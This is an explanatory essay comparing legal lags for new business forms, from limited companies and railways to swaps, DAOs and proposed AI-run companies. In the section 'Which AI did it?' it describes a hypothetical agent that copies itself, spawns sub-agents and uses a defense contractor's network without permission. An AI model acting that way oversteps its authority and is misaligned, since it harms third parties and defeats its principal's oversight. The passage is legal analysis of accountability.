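By then Congress had reversed the tax incentives. Its 1986 reform cut the top personal rate to 28 percent and the corporate rate to 34 percent. A corporation that made $100 of profit and distributed all that remained after tax now paid $34, and its shareholders paid $18.48 on the remaining $66. The members of an LLC paid $28 on the same profit. Certain small corporations could also avoid the double tax, but only under restrictions that did not apply to LLCs.

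Other states began to act in 1990. By the end of 1992, 18 had LLC laws, rising to 36 by the end of 1993 and all 50 by the end of 1996. In *The Story of LLCs*, Hamill describes ten volunteers who met by conference call every Saturday morning for two years to draft a model law. Hamill worked in the IRS's legal office during much of this period and saw the lobbying from the agency's side.

To be taxed as a partnership, an LLC usually had to dissolve easily, a weakness the GmbH had been designed to cure. Wyoming made its rules on dissolution and transfer compulsory so that its companies would pass the tax test. The IRS relaxed its requirements in December 1994 and abandoned the test in its "check-the-box" rules of December 17, 1996, which took effect on January 1, 1997. Since then, an LLC with two or more members has been taxed as a partnership by default, whatever its internal rules, unless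 it is publicly traded. This let American owners choose their own mix of permanence and protection without worrying about tax.

The number of LLCs rose from about 17,000 in 1993 to nearly 350,000 in 1997 and more than 946,000 in 2002, when they made up 12 percent of multi-owner firms. Most of that gain came from ordinary partnerships.

American federalism both delayed the LLC and made it possible. Uncertainty about how other states' courts would treat partnership associations had discouraged firms from using them. But Hamilton Brothers had to persuade only one legislature, and Hamill thinks Congress would never have approved a form that looked like a way around the corporate tax.

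### What the comparison can show

Four similar economies adopted much the same idea at very different times, so the delay did not depend simply on how much small firms needed it. It did not depend on having a model to copy either. Britain's 1905 committee did not mention the GmbH in its report, and France at first rejected the form because it was German. In each country, the law changed after some other problem or change: investor protection that burdened small firms in Germany and Britain, a border change in France, and income tax in the United States. The order of adoption also did not follow the type of legal system, since it alternated between countries with commercial codes (Germany and France) and countries with common law (Britain and the United States).

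The comparison is imperfect because the alternatives to the private limited company also differed. Small firms in Germany and France could already use limited partnerships and write partnership rules that bound outsiders, so they may have suffered less from the gap than American firms. The adoption figures cover new firms in Prussia and France, new companies in Britain, and all existing multi-owner firms in the United States, so they are not directly comparable.

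Guinnane and colleagues do not claim that the delay slowed economic growth, and their evidence could not show that it did, because all four countries they chose succeeded economically. The American economy grew very quickly without the private limited company. Guinnane and colleagues suggest that the United States had so many profitable opportunities that its firms could bear the disadvantages of an unsuitable form, which is plausible but untested. In *Business and the Choice of Organizational Form*, Lamoreaux raises the possibility that Americans formed so many corporations because they lacked other choices rather than because their corporate law was better.

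### The dates

| Clock | Germany | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1892 | 1870s | 1919 | 1874 |
| Wide use | about 1912 | 1890s | late 1920s | mid-1990s |
| Visible disaster | none | none | none | none |
| First response | 1892 | 1897, *Salomon* | 1925 | 1874, Pennsylvania |
| General statute | 1892 | 1907 | 1925 | 1977, Wyoming |
| Working enforcement | 1890s | about 1908 | late 1920s | 1988, tax ruling |
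| Settled rule | 1892 | 1907 | 1925 | 1997 |
| **Years to general statute** | | | | |
| from first use | 0 | about 30 | 6 | 103 |
| from wide use | law came first | about 15 | law came first | law came first |
| from Germany's statute | 0 | 15 | 33 | 85 |
| **Years from first use to settled rule** | 0 | about 30 | 6 | 123 |

The American column is the most debatable. Pennsylvania's 1874 act was open to almost any business, so it could be called the first general statute of the four, which would put the United States ahead of Germany. The table uses 1977 because the courts had made the earlier form too risky for most firms. Using the end of 1996, when the last states acted, would put the American statutes 104 years behind Germany's. The French count starts when France took over the GmbHs of Alsace and Lorraine, which had been legal under German rule, so its six years are a poor measure of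 how long other French firms had gone without such a form. The German settled date is also loose. It marks the basic design of the GmbH, which Guinnane and colleagues described in 2007 as virtually unchanged since 1892. But judges kept adapting the law around it for more than a century, and Max-EuP 2012's *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung (GmbH)* treats the 2008 overhaul as a break with that history.

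## The historical lags compared

Merchants in London insured one another's ships for 320 years before Parliament passed a general statute on marine insurance. Germany's private limited company had no lag, because the statute of 1892 created it. The six historical cases contain seventeen records, counting each country and each problem separately. The table gives the dates for each record, with the number of years since first use in parentheses. These numbers are approximate where the dates are.

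| Record | First use | First response | General statute | Working enforcement | Settled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-stock companies, England | 1600 | 1720 (120) | 1844 (244) | 1844 (244) | 1862 (262) |
| Marine insurance, England | 1426 | 1601 (175) | 1746 (320) | 1756 (330) | 1746 (320) |
| Life insurance, Britain | 1762 | 1870 (108) | 1870 (108) | early 1870s (110) | 1870 (108) |
| Life insurance, United States | 1812 | 1851 (39) | 1858 (46) | about 1860 (48) | 1906 (94) |
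| Limited liability, Britain | about 1800 | 1825 (25) | 1855 (55) | 1856 (56) | about 1930 (130) |
| Registration and limited liability, United States | 1780s | 1811 (25) | 1811 (25) | 1820s (40) | 1931 (145) |
| Railway safety, Britain | 1830 | 1839 (9) | 1840 (10) | 1842, new lines only (12) | 1889 (59) |
| Railroad safety, United States | 1830 | 1841 (11) | 1893 (63) | 1900 (70) | 1900 (70) |
| Railroad prices, United States | 1830 | 1871 (41) | 1887 (57) | 1906 (76) | 1906 (76) |
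| Shares, Dutch Republic | 1602 | 1610 (8) | none by 1700 | none by 1700 | none by 1700 |
| Shares, Britain | 1657 | 1697 (40) | 1844 (187) | by 1946 (289) | 1900 (243) |
| Shares, United States | about 1790 | 1792 (2) | 1911 (120) | 1934 (145) | 1934 (145) |
| Swaps, United States | 1981 | 1992 (11) | 2010 (29) | 2013 (32) | too early to say |
| Private limited company, Germany | 1892 | 1892 (0) | 1892 (0) | 1890s (under 10) | 1892 (0) |
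| Private limited company, Britain | 1870s | 1897 (20) | 1907 (30) | about 1908 (30) | 1907 (30) |
| Private limited company, France | 1919 | 1925 (6) | 1925 (6) | late 1920s (10) | 1925 (6) |
| Private limited company, United States | 1874 | 1874 (0) | 1977 (103) | 1988 (114) | 1997 (123) |

The table leaves out American workers' compensation, which dealt with the effects of machines rather than a new way of arranging people, money or risk.

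### How far the clocks move

The next table summarizes the intervals in years. Seven of sixteen general statutes came before wide use, and five of twelve came before the first visible disaster. These count as the shortest intervals in calculating the median.

| Interval | Records | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use to first response | 17 | 0 | 20 | 175 |
| First use to general statute | 16 | 0 | 56 | 320 |
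| First use to working enforcement | 16 | under 10 | 63 | 330 |
| First use to settled rule | 15 | 0 | 108 | 320 |
| Wide use to general statute | 16 | law came first | about 12 | about 170 |
| Visible disaster to general statute | 12 | law came first | 1.5 | 124 |

The typical lag ranges from under two years to more than a century, depending on where measurement starts and ends. The median is about five times as long when measured to the settled rule instead of the first response. Counting from the first disaster instead of first use cuts the median wait for a general statute to less than one-thirtieth.

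Which of two lags is longer can depend on the starting point. Counting from first use, British life insurance (108 years) looks slower than American railroad safety (63). Counting from wide use, life insurance took about 20 years and railroad safety 43, and counting from the first disaster, they took 1 and 40. Some lags are long whichever starting point is used. American railroad workers waited at least 40 years for a federal safety statute, and English joint-stock companies waited at least 124 for a general company law.

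American steamboats, which are not among the six cases, offer a rough check. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note, dates the steamboat era from the voyage of Robert Fulton's *Clermont* in 1807. Congress passed a general safety act in 1838, after 31 years, and created a central inspection service in 1871, after 64. The wait for enforcement is almost exactly the median, but that is partly luck because it depends on the starting date. John Fitch had run a regular but unprofitable steamboat service by 1790, and the wait from then was 81 years.

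### What lengthened and shortened the lags

Disasters hurried some laws. Parliament regulated life insurers a year after the Albert failed, and it legislated on railway brakes 79 days after the Armagh rail disaster. Congress passed its second steamboat act 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson in 1852, which killed at least seventy people. But no disaster preceded the private limited company in any of the four countries, and Parliament did not pass a general company law until 124 years after the South Sea crash.

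A disaster brings a statute sooner, but the statute can be poor if officials lack expertise. On April 25, 1838, the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed its first steamboat act 73 days later. The act required locally appointed inspectors to check that hulls and boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Fourteen years later, the *Henry Clay* was carrying about 500 passengers with only two lifeboats. The Armagh law worked better because British inspectors had spent years working out what to require.

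Organized opposition delayed several laws. American railroads resisted coupler rules until conflicting state laws made a national standard attractive, and in 1998 senior financial officials blocked the review of swaps. The American private limited company faced no comparable opposition, but distrustful judges and the tax system delayed it for 103 years. In Britain, limited liability became law before most businesses wanted it, despite prominent opponents.

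State capacity explains delays in enforcement better than delays in legislation. A weak state cannot keep a company register or inspect a railway, and China's little-used company law of 1904 fits that explanation. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Commission appointed its first equipment inspector six years after Congress made automatic couplers compulsory. The delay in regulating swaps counts against weak capacity as an explanation, because in 1998 the United States had two market regulators and a central bank, and Congress stopped one of the regulators from writing rules.

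Private rules probably account for the longest lags. The four longest waits for a general statute were for marine insurance, English joint-stock companies, and shares in Britain and the United States. In each case, insiders had a tolerable substitute, such as merchants' customs, deeds of settlement or stock exchange rules, so they seldom asked Parliament or Congress for help. But legislation could also be slow where no private rule existed. American railroad workers had none to protect them from the link-and-pin coupler, and they waited 63 years for a federal rule.

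Competition between jurisdictions spread some laws very fast, including American limited liability company laws after 1988. Yet over the previous century, only four states had copied a similar form that Pennsylvania introduced in 1874. Competition spread a form that was already useful but did not make an unsuitable one work. With railroad couplers, it did harm because rival state rules encouraged incompatible designs.

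Sometimes lawmakers had no concept for the problem. Lawyers before 1800 hardly treated shareholders' liability as a separate question, and in 1869 an English judge had no legal test for an insurer that could pay its current claims but not those due in twenty years. By contrast, British railway inspectors knew both the danger and the remedy, the block system, which companies were already using. Parliament still did not make it compulsory until 1889, decades after engineers proposed it.

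These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because they apply to different stages of a lag. People are slow to notice a problem they have no concept for. Opponents and private rules slow the decision to act, and a disaster can speed it up. A weak state is then slow to carry out the decision.

### Laws that permit and laws that restrain

Carvão and colleagues distinguish policies that restrict an activity from policies that enable one. Of the sixteen general statutes in the table, seven mainly enabled a form of business, by offering registration, limited liability or the private limited company. The other nine restricted an activity, such as selling swaps or running trains. The median time from first use to statute was 30 years for the enabling statutes and 63 for the restricting ones.

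That comparison makes the permitting laws look faster than they were, because few people can use a form before the law allows it. This is also why five of the seven permitting statutes came before wide use, compared with two of the nine restraining ones. It would be fairer to measure the GmbH's lag from when small German firms first needed such a form, but nobody recorded that date. A missing permission also keeps businesses from opening without causing a wreck or bank run that could speed up legislation.

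Laws that permit a form of business also differ from laws that restrain one in how they are enforced. A permissive law takes effect once courts and tax officials honor it, and Pennsylvania's 1874 form failed because judges did not honor it. A law that restrains a business needs inspectors, or victims with the means to sue. Bans are the easiest restraints to write and often come early. The Dutch ban on short selling, the Bubble Act and Barnard's Act all came long before an effective general statute and had little lasting effect on the practices they prohibited.

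### Theories of late law

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why it is hard to control a technology in time. Early on, the technology is still easy to change, but people do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and point out that scholars who cite it often neglect the rest of Collingridge's work.

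British railways fit the second half of the dilemma closely. From 1842 the Board of Trade could delay the opening of an unsafe new line, but it could not order changes to an existing one until 1889. Swaps fit too, since by 1998 officials feared that merely asking about regulation would unsettle trillions of dollars of contracts. The first half fits less often. In life insurance, for example, actuaries could calculate the reserves an insurer needed long before most American families bought a policy, and Massachusetts required reserves before the wave of insurer failures in the 1870s.

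*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the risks of a new technology can sometimes be known early, because a new machine may do harm in a familiar way, for example by emitting a pollutant that chemists already understand. The article concludes from about forty years of environmental and safety regulation that the strictest version of Collingridge's dilemma is false, though the tension is real. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before regulation caught up. The article counts such late regulation as a success only where the damage can be undone. Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded despite poor early knowledge because a few expert operators ran standardized systems with several layers of protection.

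Collingridge recommended making mistakes easy to correct and not depending on a perfect forecast. This meant keeping several technical options open, for example by relying on many small units instead of a few giant ones. Britain's company legislation of the 1850s was easy to correct to some degree, since Parliament replaced the Limited Liability Act after eleven months. By contrast, no court could dissolve the York Buildings Company.

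The pacing problem is a claim about relative speed, whereas Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if technology changed at a constant speed. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) described computing and biology as advancing exponentially while American legislatures, agencies and courts reacted more slowly than before. One of its examples is a US air pollution statute in which Congress tied cities' obligations to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically.

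The recorded lags get shorter over time. The median lag before a general statute was 244 years for arrangements that began before 1700, 56 years for those that began between 1760 and 1830, and 29 years for those that began after 1870. This trend is weaker evidence against the pacing problem than it first appears. Four of the five latest records concern the private limited company, where the law gave permission rather than imposing restraints. The table also omits arrangements that don't have a general statute yet, which makes recent lags look shorter than they are. For example, an arrangement invented in 1981 that will need two centuries to get its statute cannot be in the table yet. The only arrangement in the table from the past fifty years is swaps.

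A lag also matters more when the technology changes quickly. The long delay in requiring the block system led to deaths, but the system was still the right remedy in 1889. Marchant and colleagues' book is about rules that describe a technology at one moment and soon go out of date. When that happens, a short lag can be as damaging as the long one was for the railways.

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) addresses the prior question of when new technology requires new law. Some technologies, such as the electric can opener, did not require any. Bennett Moses identifies four situations in which people reasonably call for legal change, and each occurs in the historical cases.

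- **A need for special rules.** Ordinary contract law did not make life insurers hold reserves.
- **Uncertainty about existing rules.** Swap dealers did not know whether courts would treat their contracts as illegal futures or as bets.
- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** Rules for protecting public investors in Germany and Britain burdened small firms that had none.
- **Rules whose justification has disappeared.** Early railway acts assumed that members of the public would run their own vehicles on the track.

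This list is more useful than a single measure of lateness because different institutions can solve different problems. A court can remove uncertainty with one decision, as the House of Lords did for one-man companies in *Salomon*, but only a legislature can create an inspectorate. Bennett Moses also warns against picturing law and technology in a race, because neither is a single thing with a measurable position.

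That warning applies especially to organizational technologies. Bennett Moses contrasts railroads, whose builders were not trying to affect the law, with lawyers' inventions designed to do so, such as tax loopholes. Many forms of business are more like tax loopholes than railroads. Lawyers designed the deed of settlement to get around partnership law, and Hamilton Brothers' advisers designed the limited liability company to pass a tax test. Some apparent legal lag therefore results from people designing around the law.

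### Does law really trail behind?

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's program in science and technology studies, rejects the usual view that facts and machines come first and norms follow. She gave the Clarendon Law Lectures on the subject in November 2025, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026). The abstract published by the University of Oxford describes the usual view as a profound misrepresentation. Jasanoff argues instead for "co-production", the idea that law and science together shape what exists and what people consider acceptable.

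Jasanoff (2007) suggests in *Making Order* that the idea of lag persists anyway, partly because legal inventions are easy to miss. Scientists win prizes for novelty, while judges have to present new rules as applications of old ones. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that courts could no more stop scientific inquiry than King Canute could command the tides. Yet the Court had in effect created a new kind of property, which companies could then invest in and sell.

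The history of companies strongly supports Jasanoff on this point. A royal charter made the English East India Company a legal person, and a German statute created the GmbH. Dutch judges helped make a share market possible by deciding who owned a disputed share. In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield goes further and argues that law is often far ahead of technology. Massachusetts' reserve law is a modest example of this.

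But the people who needed protection often waited a long time for it. English sailors waited until 1746 for a statute against insuring a ship for more than the owner could lose, and American brakemen waited until 1893 for a federal coupler law. Jasanoff also thinks legal protections usually arrive after the technology, according to Joyner's (2016) review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*. So law is present from the beginning and helps to create the new thing, while rules protecting outsiders tend to come later.

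A different objection is that lateness may be good. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, and then pass laws that protect established firms, discourage experiments and become outdated. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law requiring social media sites to check users' ages, after which the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. On this view, general rules on contract, injury, property and fraud can handle most new problems, and new legislation should be "rare, modest, and general".

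The Bubble Act strongly supports Dickinson's argument, since the South Sea Company wanted the law and used it against smaller rivals. Britain's Companies Act of 1900, which raised costs for small firms, also fits. Another common example is Britain's Red Flag Acts, which required someone to walk ahead of a road locomotive. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* counts them among the laws that did unintended harm.

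Dickinson's faith in general law is harder to reconcile with the accident cases. Judges applying ordinary principles decided that a railroad worker accepted the risk of a colleague's carelessness, and that a passenger's claim ended when the passenger died. American railroad workers also kept dying between cars for years after automatic couplers were invented. The measured harm from hurried laws in these cases is smaller, since even the Bubble Act probably had little effect on the English economy. However, deaths caused by a late rule are recorded and businesses that never started are not, so the comparison probably understates the harm from haste.

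### What seventeen records can support

The selection of cases biases the results in two directions. Historians write about practices that eventually acquired important laws, so innovations that ordinary contract law handled from the start are largely missing. This makes legal systems look late more often than they were. Nobody has counted these innovations, so the proportion of new arrangements that needed new law is unknown. Arrangements that still lack a statute they need are also missing, which makes lags look shorter than they are.

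The records are not independent, either. Parliament's company act of 1844 is the general statute for both English joint-stock companies and British shares, and France adopted its private limited company after inheriting German ones. Fourteen of the seventeen records come from Britain and the United States. Even seventeen independent records would be too few to separate the six causes, which can combine in 64 ways if each is either present or absent.

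A small sample can still refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough. In these cases, lawmakers did not always wait for a disaster, and capable states did not always legislate quickly. Comparisons between countries are also fairly strong evidence that the technology alone did not set the length of the lag. Massachusetts required life insurers to hold reserves twelve years before Britain even required them to publish their accounts in a set form, although families in both places were buying much the same product. But the median lag of 56 years is a poor basis for predicting how long the law will take to catch up with any new arrangement.

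## Blockchain organizations and companies run by AI, 2016 to 2026

Vermont passed a statute for blockchain companies two years after the first large blockchain organization failed. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on companies run by AI before such companies were common. In both forms, software does work that directors, treasurers or managers used to do.

### How a token vote works

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner can alter it. It can also store programs, called smart contracts, that run exactly as written. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money in such a program. Its members hold tokens, which they can sell and which usually carry votes.

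Suppose a hundred people each pay $1,000 into a program and receive one token. One member proposes paying a designer $5,000. If most votes are in favor, the program sends the money. No treasurer can block the payment or run off with the fund, as one could with the neighbors' bicycle jar. But if a thief exploits a mistake in the code to take money, nobody can stop that payment either.

The first large decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) was called The DAO. People connected with a German start-up, Slock.it, opened it on April 30, 2016, as an investment fund without managers. In four weeks it sold 1.15 billion tokens for about 12 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, then worth about $150 million. On June 17 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from the fund.

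The mistake was in the order of three steps. When a member left and asked for their money, the program did the following.

1. It checked how much the member was owed.
2. It sent the money.
3. It reduced the member's balance.

The attacker collected the money with another program, which responded to each payment at step 2 by requesting another. Step 3 had not yet happened, so the recorded balance was unchanged and The DAO's program kept paying.

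The code held any money withdrawn this way for 27 days. On July 20 most of the computers running Ethereum switched to a revised record, which moved the stolen ether to where token holders could reclaim it. A minority kept the old record, which survives as a separate currency. Investors had joined on the understanding that the code was final, but a loose community of programmers and computer operators overruled it once enough money was at stake. Victims of smaller thefts could hardly count on the same treatment.

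### Old law reaches the token holders

The SEC published a report on The DAO on July 25, 2017, thirteen months after the theft. It applied a Supreme Court test from 1946, under which an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The DAO's token holders voted, but Slock.it had picked "curators" who decided which proposals could come to a vote, and the holders were too scattered and anonymous to act together. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities under the acts of 1933 and 1934 but chose not to prosecute anyone.

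The courts took longer to deal with members' liability. The company bZeroX ran software that let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In 2021 it passed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and one founder told the community that this would leave regulators with nobody able to comply with their demands. On September 22, 2022, the CFTC imposed a $250,000 penalty on the company and its two founders, and sued the DAO for running an illegal trading business.

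The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association whose members were the token holders who had voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that Congress had not authorized this theory of liability and that it would discourage token holders from taking part in governance. This is a serious objection, because the theory would make holders liable even if they had voted to obey the law, but not those who ignored the vote.

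The CFTC served its court papers on Ooki DAO through the DAO's online help chat and discussion forum. A federal judge accepted that method, ruled in December 2022 that a DAO could be sued as an association, and in June 2023 ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The DAO never appeared in court, and the judgment did not decide whether an ordinary token holder would have to pay.

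Private lawsuits went further. In March 2023, another federal court in California let users who had lost about $1.7 million in a theft from the same software pursue a claim that the token holders were general partners, each liable for all of the organization's debts. In November 2024, a judge ruled similarly on Lido DAO and kept three large investment firms in the case as possible partners. Both rulings, made before any trial, rest on much the same idea as *Waugh v. Carver* (1793), so a token holder in California in 2024 was in a position much like that of a shareholder in an English unincorporated company two centuries earlier.

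### The state statutes

American states had already begun to offer blockchain organizations a legal form. Vermont created the "blockchain-based limited liability company" in 2018. Wyoming passed the first statute written specifically for DAOs, which took effect on July 1, 2021. It let a DAO register as an LLC if its name identified it as a DAO and its founding document said whether members or an algorithm would manage it. An algorithm could manage it only if the members could update the code, a sensible requirement after the 2016 hack of The DAO. A DAO that approved no proposal and took no action for a year would dissolve. Tennessee, Utah and New Hampshire later passed their own versions.

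A state can limit the liability of a DAO's members, but it cannot exempt them from federal law. American CryptoFed, which Wyoming recognized as its first DAO in July 2021, tried to register its tokens with the SEC. By November the SEC had started proceedings to stop the registration, alleging that the filings were misleading and left out required information.

There are few reliable counts of the organizations using these statutes. Registrations would be a poor measure, because a Wyoming LLC costs $100 to form and many are probably shells. There is some indirect evidence that the first design suited few large DAOs. In 2024 Wyoming added a second form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, for groups of at least a hundred members. It involves much less paperwork for members, who may not know one another's names. Token holders of Uniswap, which runs one of the largest cryptocurrency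 exchanges, voted to adopt it in 2025, after the Lido ruling had shown large holders what they could lose.

### Can software run a company?

DAOs have members who vote, but a company run by an AI agent, a system that plans and acts on its own toward a goal, may have nobody making its daily decisions. American law already comes close to allowing this. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but LLC statutes generally let owners write their own management rules. In the 2010s, the law professor Shawn Bayern described the simplest route, in which a founder forms an LLC, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraws. In many states an LLC with no members dissolves after 90 days, but the founder can avoid this by staying on as a passive owner.

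Some legislatures have tried to rule out AI personhood in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI as a person. These laws do not directly address Bayern's scheme, in which the legal person is the company and the software is only what the company has agreed to obey. A 2025 Ohio bill came closer by proposing to bar AI systems from serving as company officers or directors.

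### Argentina's automated companies

On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the companies law of 1972 and create two new forms, the DAO and the "automated company". The bill required a DAO's administrators to be human and its members to be identified. Its rules for automated companies were looser. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) describes an automated company as any company that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Such a company had to declare the automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its assets for harm that its agents caused.

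Milei and Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the plan in the *Financial Times* in June. Abel reports that they credited the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 with giving the world the limited liability company and releasing the full potential of capitalism. They argued that AI likewise needs its own legal form and freedom from premature regulation. Their historical claim is weak because the Dutch charter had no rule on ordinary shareholders' liability. The charter was also a grant to one firm, while the Argentine form would be open to anyone.

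Sturzenegger told a Senate committee on June 24 that there was no reason to think companies without humans would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). A rival bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados), also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes human responsibility.

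The government gave way on August 19, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She spoke of "physical, human" control, but also said that the management body should include at least one *persona jurídica* (legal person) competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be another company. If the final text allows a company to fill this role, the responsible party could be a firm with hardly any money, which would leave victims no better off.

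The bill is still not law. Abel notes that it was in committee in early October, and it is not among the eleven items the president set for the special session of December 2026, according to the full list in Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Congress can consider only the listed items in such a session, so the bill must wait until 2027 unless the government adds it to the list.

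### Delaware's trial

Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, has proposed a more cautious version. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) set out the plan on July 14 in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would be a separate legal entity that an AI agent manages from day to day. It could own property, make commitments and go to court in its own name. Its one member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would owe the AIC's debts only after failing to fund it or using it for fraud or a willful violation of law.

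AICs could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's chief justice would decide whom to admit. Each AIC would have to log its activities. It would also have to tell everyone it deals with that it is a test, that the state does not endorse it, when the test ends and how to complain. Officials could suspend an AIC or ask a court to dissolve it. Banking would be excluded, and the program would end after 30 months.

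Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are not neutral. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. They argue that banning AI-run companies would fail because the activity would move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Their argument is plausible for software that trades cryptocurrency, but less so for a business that needs a bank account, a lease or a local license.

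### Which AI did it?

Argentina and Delaware both assume that a victim knows which company to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think that identifying whom to sue is the hardest part. They imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because something in the swarm used a defense contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI made the decision.

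Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human who can be investigated or sued, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another, so that the agent that did the harm can be penalized. They want both because agents make many decisions that no human sees. They argue that an agent has a reason to behave if it expects a fine to set back its goals, whether or not it is conscious.

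The solution Arbel and colleagues propose is the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run. The government would record its owners and issue it a secure digital certificate. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's only if made with that certificate. The AI manager could lend limited permissions to other agents. Because every agent needs money and computing power, the manager would have good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose agents work against each other would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect that the remaining A-corps would in time behave like single agents with stable goals, which the law could influence in the ordinary way.

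The argument is convincing about why a legal name and a pot of assets are useful. It is weaker where it relies on failure to weed out bad A-corps, because outsiders would bear some of the losses in the meantime. Fines also deter little when an A-corp has little to lose. An A-corp with $50,000 that gambles on an illegal scheme risks the same $50,000 whether the damage is $100,000 or $10 million.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes registering the agents themselves, in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status with certain protections, which are meant to attract volunteers. Full registration requires a bond, which is money pledged in advance to pay claims, and a contract, readable by both people and software, that settles how to resolve disputes. Werbach expects insurers to use the records to price the risk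 of each agent, so that the system would keep itself going without government orders. (Registering the most capable AI models with a government is a separate proposal.)

Arbel and colleagues disagree with making A-corps voluntary and would require them in fields such as finance and health care. English history supports them, since hardly any existing companies volunteered to register in 1844. Insurers would also face the same problem as with the 1693 convoy, many losses at once, because a flaw in an AI model used by a thousand companies could hit them all in the same week.

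The schemes differ most in who pays when the company cannot. Suppose a company run by an AI has $50,000 and causes $1 million in losses to people who never chose to deal with it.

| Scheme | What victims could reach beyond the $50,000 |
|---|---|
| Argentina, May 2026 bill | nothing, unless a court disregards the company |
| Argentina, August 2026 change | perhaps the responsible person's assets; wording not final |
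| Delaware AIC | the member's assets, if the company was underfunded or the member committed fraud or a willful violation |
| A-corp | the owners' assets, where they could reasonably have prevented the harm |
| Werbach, full registration | the bond |

### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the Argentine plan within days of the *Financial Times* article. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the three proponents of the A-corp, summarizes his objection as a warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. They reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the only choice is whether they do so anonymously or under names and assets that the law can reach. They concede that the objection has force against Argentina's bill, whose naming rule they call "a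 label, not a leash" and which has no registry of agents, digital keys or disclosure of owners.

The reply answers the worry about anonymity but does much less to address power, which seems to be what Harari meant. A fully registered company can still buy other companies, hire lobbyists and outlive its founders, as the East India companies did. Human ownership is some protection, but shareholders who never check what managers do are already a familiar problem in companies run by humans. Arbel and colleagues do list AI oligarchy among the objections to their scheme.

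### A form before its users

Offering a legal form early can work, as it did with Germany's GmbH. But courts could find a GmbH's owners, and the law required a large minimum capital. Pennsylvania's partnership association was offered just as early and failed. So far, the DAO statutes have been less successful than the GmbH but more successful than the partnership association.

In each of those cases, the early law spared founders a wait but did nothing by itself to protect outsiders. Argentina's original bill, like Britain's company act of 1856, relied on a word in the company's name. "Limited" gave fair warning to a supplier who could ask for cash, but it didn't help a stranger whom the company injured, and an AI agent that trades, drives or gives advice can injure many strangers. Argentina was about to repeat this old mistake, but objections in the Senate exposed it within three months.

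Delaware's plan is better designed. It ties the liability shield to capital, and it expires unless legislators act, so a mistake would be easier to undo than in a permanent statute. However, the agents in use when the trial ends may be very different from those it tested. Legislators will also learn little about fraud from it, since the people most likely to misuse an AI-run company won't apply.

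### The dates

| Clock | DAOs, United States | Companies run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 2016 | about 2025 |
| Wide use | about 2021 | not yet |
| Visible disaster | 2016, The DAO | none yet |
| First response | 2018, Vermont | 2022, Idaho |
| General statute | 2021, Wyoming | none yet |
| Working enforcement | 2023, Ooki DAO | none yet |
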